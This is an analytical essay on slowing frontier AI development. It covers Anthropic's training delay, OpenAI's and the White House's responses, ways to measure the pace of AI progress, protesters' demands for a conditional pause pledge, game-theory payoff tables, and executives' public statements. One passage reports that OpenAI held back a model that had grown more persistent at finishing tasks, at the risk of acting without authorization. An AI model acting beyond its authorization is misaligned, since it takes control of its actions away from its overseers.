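The delay to pretraining has a clearer condition than the general promise. Anthropic will wait beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress. It is still judging itself, but it has to do so by a certain date and about a particular model.

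In the weeks before the essay, some of Anthropic's critics demanded much more than these measures. On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

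### How OpenAI and the White House responded

OpenAI has also been slowing some of its work. On September 28, it postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against the risk of the model acting without authorization.

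A few hours after Amodei published his November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, posted OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, which is close to Amodei's fifth principle. They also said that OpenAI had taken a step with its next flagship model similar to Anthropic's training delay, as Deutscher reported.

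OpenAI and Anthropic want to limit different things. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and want AI companies to agree on them. Their proposal limits how smart AI may be at a given time, whereas Amodei's waiting period limits how quickly it advances. OpenAI also called it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI.

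Two of the leading developers were delaying major models at about the same time, which weakens the claim that a company that slows down will fall behind. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI was following Anthropic's example, since OpenAI had its own safety problems that autumn and had probably been preparing its post for more than a few hours.

The White House took up parts of Amodei's September plan without endorsing a slowdown. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge is a weaker form of his first step, since an outside auditor doesn't necessarily have an employee's access. The administration also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised. A hotline would help in an emergency and might build some trust, but it is much less than an agreement about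 how fast either country develops AI.

His second step, limits on the rate of progress in democratic countries, has advanced the least. It is also the step that would most directly affect Anthropic's speed.

### How to measure the pace

Any limit on the pace of AI development needs a way to measure that pace. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified level of capability gets built in a given place. To apply that definition, a regulator would have to know how capable a model is, and preferably predict this before the company trains it.

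In their November post, Altman and Brockman recommended perplexity as an important measure for monitoring AI. Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss, so a better model has a lower score. It is precise, and a company can calculate it throughout a training run, long before the model can do useful work.

Kaplan responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. His main objection was that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Two models could have the same loss, but one could be far better at writing code or running experiments because its developer had trained it longer on those tasks.

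Kaplan's article also gives reasons to doubt the computing power used to train a model as a measure. He wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier, so a law that applied only above that level would have missed them. Public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models have also usually been too high, so outsiders can't enforce such a limit without the company's own records.

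Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That gives some support to the AI Futures Project's proposal to limit the computing power a company uses for all its research, including experiments, not just the size of its largest training run. This limit would be harder to get around by finding a better algorithm, because researchers need computing power to find one. But a company would have to show inspectors how it divides its computers between research and customers, which is one of the things Anthropic has proposed to report.

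A waiting period avoids some of these problems, because an evaluator with access to a company's records can check whether 14 days have passed. But someone still has to decide which models advance the frontier. A company that improved its model a little every week could argue that no single version was a significant advance, and so never have to wait.

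## The request for a pledge to stop if rivals also stop

Anthropic started its 14-day wait and delayed its training run without waiting for other companies to do the same. Some campaigners have instead asked Amodei to promise publicly that Anthropic will stop developing more capable models if every other leading developer also stops. Anthropic could make this promise today and keep training until its rivals stopped.

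### Who asked, and for what

The request goes back to two hunger strikes in September 2025, which had different aims. Guido Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Zhou (2025) reported that on September 2 he delivered a letter asking Amodei to stop developing advanced AI. According to The San Francisco Standard (2025), he gave the letter to a security guard in the lobby and planned to keep fasting until Amodei agreed to meet him.

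Michaël Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind in London in support of Reichstadter but asked for less. He wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise not to release new frontier models if rival laboratories made the same promise, according to Particle.news' *Hunger Strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind Push for Coordinated Pause*.

Trazzi took a stricter version of this request to Anthropic on March 21, 2026, when his group marched on the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The invitation from Stop The AI Race (2026) asked every chief executive to "publicly commit to pausing frontier AI development if every other lab does the same." The pledge covered development as well as releases, so a company couldn't comply by keeping its new models for internal use. The organizers complained that a month earlier Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to pause.

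Estimates of the turnout vary. Two days before the march, Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, expected about 140 people. The event page lists 189 people as having gone, probably a count of registrations. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026), a local television report, described "dozens" outside Anthropic.

The group marched again on July 11, this time with a coalition of 13 organizations, and the condition now included China. The novelist Robin Sloan joined because the demand was specific. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) praised the demand's "elegance" and said he would have stayed away from a march with the general message that AI is bad.

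Other protesters have asked Anthropic to stop even if its rivals do not. On November 23, Elliot Callender began posting daily updates from a hunger strike outside the company's offices, demanding that it stop work on recursive self-improvement and stop training AI altogether. Callender also wants Anthropic to spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026).

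| Date | Who asked | What they asked for | Turnout | Does it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Reichstadter, at Anthropic | Stop developing advanced AI | One hunger striker | No |
| September 2025 | Trazzi, at Google DeepMind | Promise no new frontier releases if rivals promise the same | A small hunger strike | Yes |
| March 21, 2026 | Stop the AI Race | Promise to pause frontier development if every other major laboratory does | Dozens, or up to 189 | Yes |
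| July 11, 2026 | Stop the AI Race and other groups | The same promise, with China included | About 200 expected | Yes |
| September 17, 2026 | Stop the AI Race | San Francisco's government should declare an emergency and enforce a pause | No figure | No, but it would bind only companies in the city |
| November 19, 2026 | Protesters at Anthropic | Ban recursive self-improvement | About 100 | No |
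| From November 23, 2026 | Callender, at Anthropic | Stop training AI and lobby for a treaty | One hunger striker, with others joining for Thanksgiving | No |

Senator Sanders's August letter to Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg belongs with the requests simply to stop, although it went to three rivals at once.

### How the pledge answers the argument from competition

Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, its rivals would carry on, a less careful company would take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its influence. None of this could happen if the pledge's condition worked properly, because Anthropic would not stop until its rivals did. A company would therefore need a different reason to refuse the pledge.

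The campaigners also want the promises to come before the systems for verifying them. Trazzi told Campbell that once everyone agreed to a conditional pause, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI." Anthropic has put verification first. In June, it described systems that would let developers verify that others had stopped, and said what it expected to do "if such systems existed."

There are reasons to start with either the pledge or the means of verifying it. A promise to stop is worth little if nobody can check whether rivals have stopped. But a verification system is expensive and diplomatically difficult to build, and governments have more reason to build one if the companies have already said they would use it.

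### When a promise is enough

Whether a promise would change anything depends on what each company would want to do if the others stopped. Suppose there are only two companies, Anthropic and one rival. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for each company, with Anthropic's first.

In the first case, each company gains by continuing whatever the other does:

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
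|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Anthropic continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival stops, Anthropic gets 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If the rival continues, Anthropic gets 2 by continuing and 1 by stopping. Anthropic does better by continuing either way, and so does the rival. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both continue and get 2, although both would get 3 by stopping together.

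A promise alone doesn't help here. If both companies promise to stop, each can still improve its result from 3 to 4 by secretly breaking its word. They need a reliable way to detect cheating and a penalty for it larger than 1.

In the second case, each company prefers to stop if the other does:

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic stops** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Anthropic continues** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

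Now neither company wants to cheat once both have stopped, because cheating would lower its result from 4 to 3. But both may still keep racing if neither trusts the other to stop. In this example, stopping is the better choice only if a company thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to stop too. At 30%, stopping is worth 1.9 on average and continuing is worth 2.3. If a public promise raises the likelihood to 70%, stopping is worth 3.1 and continuing is worth 2.7.

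This confidence is harder to reach when there are more companies. If Anthropic had four rivals and thought each was 80% likely to stop, independently of the others, the chance that all four would stop would be only 41%. A conditional promise is especially useful in that situation because no company has to risk stopping first.

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma without checking that it is one. Axios did so in July, reasoning that everyone might be safer slowing down together but any company or country that slowed alone risked defeat. That is true in both tables, which differ in whether a company would still want to race after everyone else had stopped.

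Singapore Law Watch's opinion article *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break* makes two arguments, one matching each table. It says that whoever keeps training while the others stop will win, which is the temptation in the first table. It also says nobody will pause because nobody expects rivals to. That is the problem in the second table, and promises can reduce it.

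Even in the first case, the companies may not need a court or a world government to punish cheating, because they can punish it by resuming. Suppose the payoffs in the first table are monthly and the pause lasts 12 months. A company that keeps to the pause gets 36. A company that cheats gets 4 a month until the other catches it, and 2 a month after that. If the other takes three months to catch it, the cheater gets 30, which is less than it would have got by complying. A company gains by cheating only if it stays hidden for more than six months. But this calculation assumes that a secret lead isn't permanent. If three months of hidden progress would give one company a decisive advantage, the threat to resume would not deter it.

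### What Amodei said at Davos

Amodei discussed the pace of AI development with Hassabis at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. The Forum published a transcript made with speech recognition software. Hassabis said "a slightly slower pace" might be good so that society could get AI right, but that this would require some coordination. Amodei thought AI could surpass people at everything in one to two years, whereas Hassabis expected to have five to ten, and Amodei told him, "I prefer your timelines."

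Amodei then asked, in effect, why they couldn't slow down to match Hassabis's timeline. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told him he could just slow down. Amodei said he couldn't, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and it would be very hard to have an enforceable agreement with them. But if the United States stopped selling chips to China, he said, the competition would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out."

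Stop the AI Race's invitation quoted Amodei as saying he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were in the race. Those words aren't in the transcript, although the meaning is close. The organizers left out the part about chips, and Amodei was talking about a slower pace, not a pause. He also didn't say how OpenAI, xAI or Meta would fit into an arrangement between two people.

The remarks still show which table Amodei thinks applies. He described his situation with Hassabis as something like the second, in which both would rather slow down together and need only to agree, and the situation with China as the first, in which an agreement is worthless unless someone can enforce it. If he is right, a conditional promise would work well for the companies he was talking about but poorly for China.

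He may be wrong about the companies. An executive who planned to race ahead during a joint pause would also say he wanted one, and the temptation to break the pause is large. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to hopes about AI.

### Anthropic's other answers

Anthropic did not respond publicly to Reichstadter's protest while The San Francisco Standard was reporting on it, and it doesn't appear to have responded to the March or July marches. Its answers to the request therefore come from statements it made on other occasions.

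Anthropic came closest to this pledge in a June 2026 essay by Favaro and Clark, who wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" once verification was possible, provided that Anthropic's leading rivals could be seen to do the same. When he announced the July march, Trazzi objected that expecting to do something isn't committing to it. He is right, and "slow down or temporarily pause" is also loose, because it would let Anthropic slow down a little while its rivals stopped completely.

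In November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." A week later, Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) reported that he would support only a verifiable global pause that included China, and that he warned against an American delay without one. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei opposes a unilateral AI pause unless China joins* (2026) said the condition applied to Anthropic too. It can't apply to every kind of slowdown, since Anthropic had just delayed its own training run.

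A pause that includes China would remove his worry about authoritarian states building AI first, but not his other two reasons for calling a pause undesirable. So either he gives those two less weight than he implied in the November essay, or he was thinking mainly of a pause without China when he wrote it.

His reported use of "only if" also matters, because other developers can infer from it when Anthropic would not pause, but they need to know when it would. A chief executive's support for a global freeze is not quite a promise that his company would join one.

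| Date | Who | Answer | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Anthropic | No public response to the hunger strike | No reply |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Would like a slower pace, and could work it out with Hassabis if China lacked chips | Says a joint slowdown would be good |
| March and July 2026 | Anthropic | No public response found to the marches | No reply |
| June 2026 | Favaro and Clark, for the Anthropic Institute | "Expect" that Anthropic would slow or pause if others verifiably did | Says a joint pause would be good, and predicts that Anthropic would join |
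| June 2026 | Clark, in interviews | Wants the industry to have a brake pedal, but "we're going to keep building it" | Says the ability to pause would be good |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, endorsing the employee petition | Supports building tools to pace AI internationally | Says the ability to slow down would be good |
| August 2026 | Amodei | No answer found to Sanders's letter | No reply |
| November 2026 | Amodei | A pause is "infeasible and undesirable" | Refusal |
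| December 2026 | Amodei | Supports a pause only if it is global, verifiable and includes China | Says a joint pause would be acceptable |

None of these is the pledge, which Anthropic has not made as of early December 2026. The June essay comes closest because it is the only text in which the company says what it would do if others stopped.

The hundreds of employees who signed the July petition spoke for themselves, as did Carlsmith in his essay on restraint, so they could not commit Anthropic to stopping if rivals also stop.

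Anthropic's one firm promise that depends on its rivals is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits it to delay until its protections match those of careful competitors. Because the promise depends on how safe the rivals are, it could apply while all of them were still training, and it would end as soon as Anthropic caught up on safety, even if they had stopped.

### What Hassabis and Altman have said

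Trazzi says Hassabis "finally agreed that he would pause if everyone else also paused," and links to a clip posted by the journalist Emily Chang. His group's invitation describes Hassabis only as "open to" a conditional pause. Either way, Hassabis went further than Amodei had by then. In July, Hassabis proposed an American standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch and could coordinate a "slowdown" among the frontier laboratories if it found major risks, as Semafor reported.

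Hassabis's answer is the closest the head of a leading laboratory has come to making a pledge, but a remark in an interview doesn't bind Google, which owns DeepMind.

Altman has not made the pledge either. He said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, and told reporters that pacing was in everyone's interest. Both remarks support slowing down together, but neither commits OpenAI to stopping if its rivals do. The marchers also cited OpenAI's charter, which they said commits the company to stop competing if another laboratory is closer to artificial general intelligence. OpenAI could honor that commitment without anyone pausing AI development, because the leading laboratory could keep going.

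### The terms a usable pledge would need

The pledge "We will stop if everyone else does" is vague. For example, it is unclear whether rivals have to stop or only make the same promise. If every company promises to stop after the others have stopped, they could all make the pledge and keep training. Setting a date solves this problem because the companies can then stop together.

The table gives one possible set of terms. The lengths of time are only illustrations.

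| Term | A possible version | Has Anthropic accepted it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies count | A published list of American, British and Chinese developers, updated every six months | Partly. It refers to developers "at or near the frontier" in several countries, and Amodei wants China included, but there is no list |
| What stops | Training any model more capable than the best one already released, and research aimed at doing so | No. It has mentioned slowing or pausing "frontier AI development" without defining it |
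| Proof | Evaluators inside each company confirm that the work has stopped | In principle. It wants verification and has admitted evaluators, but not for this purpose |
| Start | All the companies stop 30 days after the last one on the list signs | No. It says a pause needs an agreed trigger but hasn't proposed one |
| End | After 12 months, unless the companies renew it | No. It says a pause needs agreed terms for lifting it but hasn't proposed any |
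| Exit | A company may resume 14 days after the evaluators report that another has broken the agreement | No text found |
| Who decides disputes | A panel that the companies name in advance | No. It says someone must adjudicate but hasn't said who |

Anthropic has accepted more of the principle than of the details. It could fairly easily publish a draft pledge with its preferred terms, and other companies could then say which parts they rejected. Antitrust lawyers would need to review such a draft, but each company could publish its own without first negotiating with the others.

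### Would the pledge achieve anything?

Some people think the pledge is too easy, because a company can take credit for promising to stop and go on as before if the condition will never be met. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made a related complaint about the July petition. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

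The campaigners reply that each promise makes the next one easier to ask for. Stop The AI Race (2026) wrote in an early version of its invitation that Hassabis had "taken the first step" and that it was now Musk, Altman and Amodei's turn. This strategy is reasonable if the companies are in the situation shown in the second table, where the main obstacle is doubt about what the others would do, but it would achieve much less in the situation shown in the first.

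The complaint also doesn't explain why Anthropic hasn't made the promise in the more than eight months since the march in March. If making the pledge has no downside, Anthropic gains nothing by refusing. One likely reason is that many people believed Anthropic had already promised to pause, and the company drew heavy criticism when it replaced that promise in February. It may not want to make another that it might have to break or explain away. That would be a good reason to word a pledge carefully, but not to refuse to make one.

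Ambiguous evidence is a harder problem, and it made Irving doubt conditional pauses. OpenAI paused its own training after the July break-ins. If Anthropic had already made the pledge, people might have disagreed about whether that pause counted, because nobody had said how long a pause had to last or what it had to cover. A company under commercial pressure would probably decide the pause didn't count.

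In that early invitation, the organizers proposed having independent auditors check compliance. That would take the decision away from the company with the most to lose. It also seems more practical than it did in March because METR now has evaluators inside Anthropic, although Anthropic's rivals would have to give evaluators similar access. An exit clause would also help by limiting Anthropic's loss to a few weeks if it stopped because of a false report that a rival had stopped. But auditors can inspect only the projects they know about, so a secret project could still defeat the pledge.

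Amodei's most frequent objection concerns China. The economist Christian Catalini raised the same issue in response to the petition, asking, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" The Internet Governance Project's doubts about enforcing a pause on large countries also apply here.

Trazzi's group answered the first point in July by adding China to the condition. Anthropic would then not have to stop while Chinese developers continued, and it could resume if they agreed to stop and then cheated. But one government's refusal would keep the pledge from ever taking effect, so the complaint that it is too easy to make would apply again.

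A narrower pledge might avoid this. The American companies and Google DeepMind could promise to stop together for no longer than their lead over China, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months at most. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei wrote in his November essay that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei was defending a slowdown there, but the same advantage could allow a short joint pause. That would fit what he said at Davos better than the global pledge does, because it needs only the companies he was confident he could reach an agreement with, or a few more like them. The companies would give up some or all of their lead over China during the pause, so they would have to be sure they had a good use for the time.
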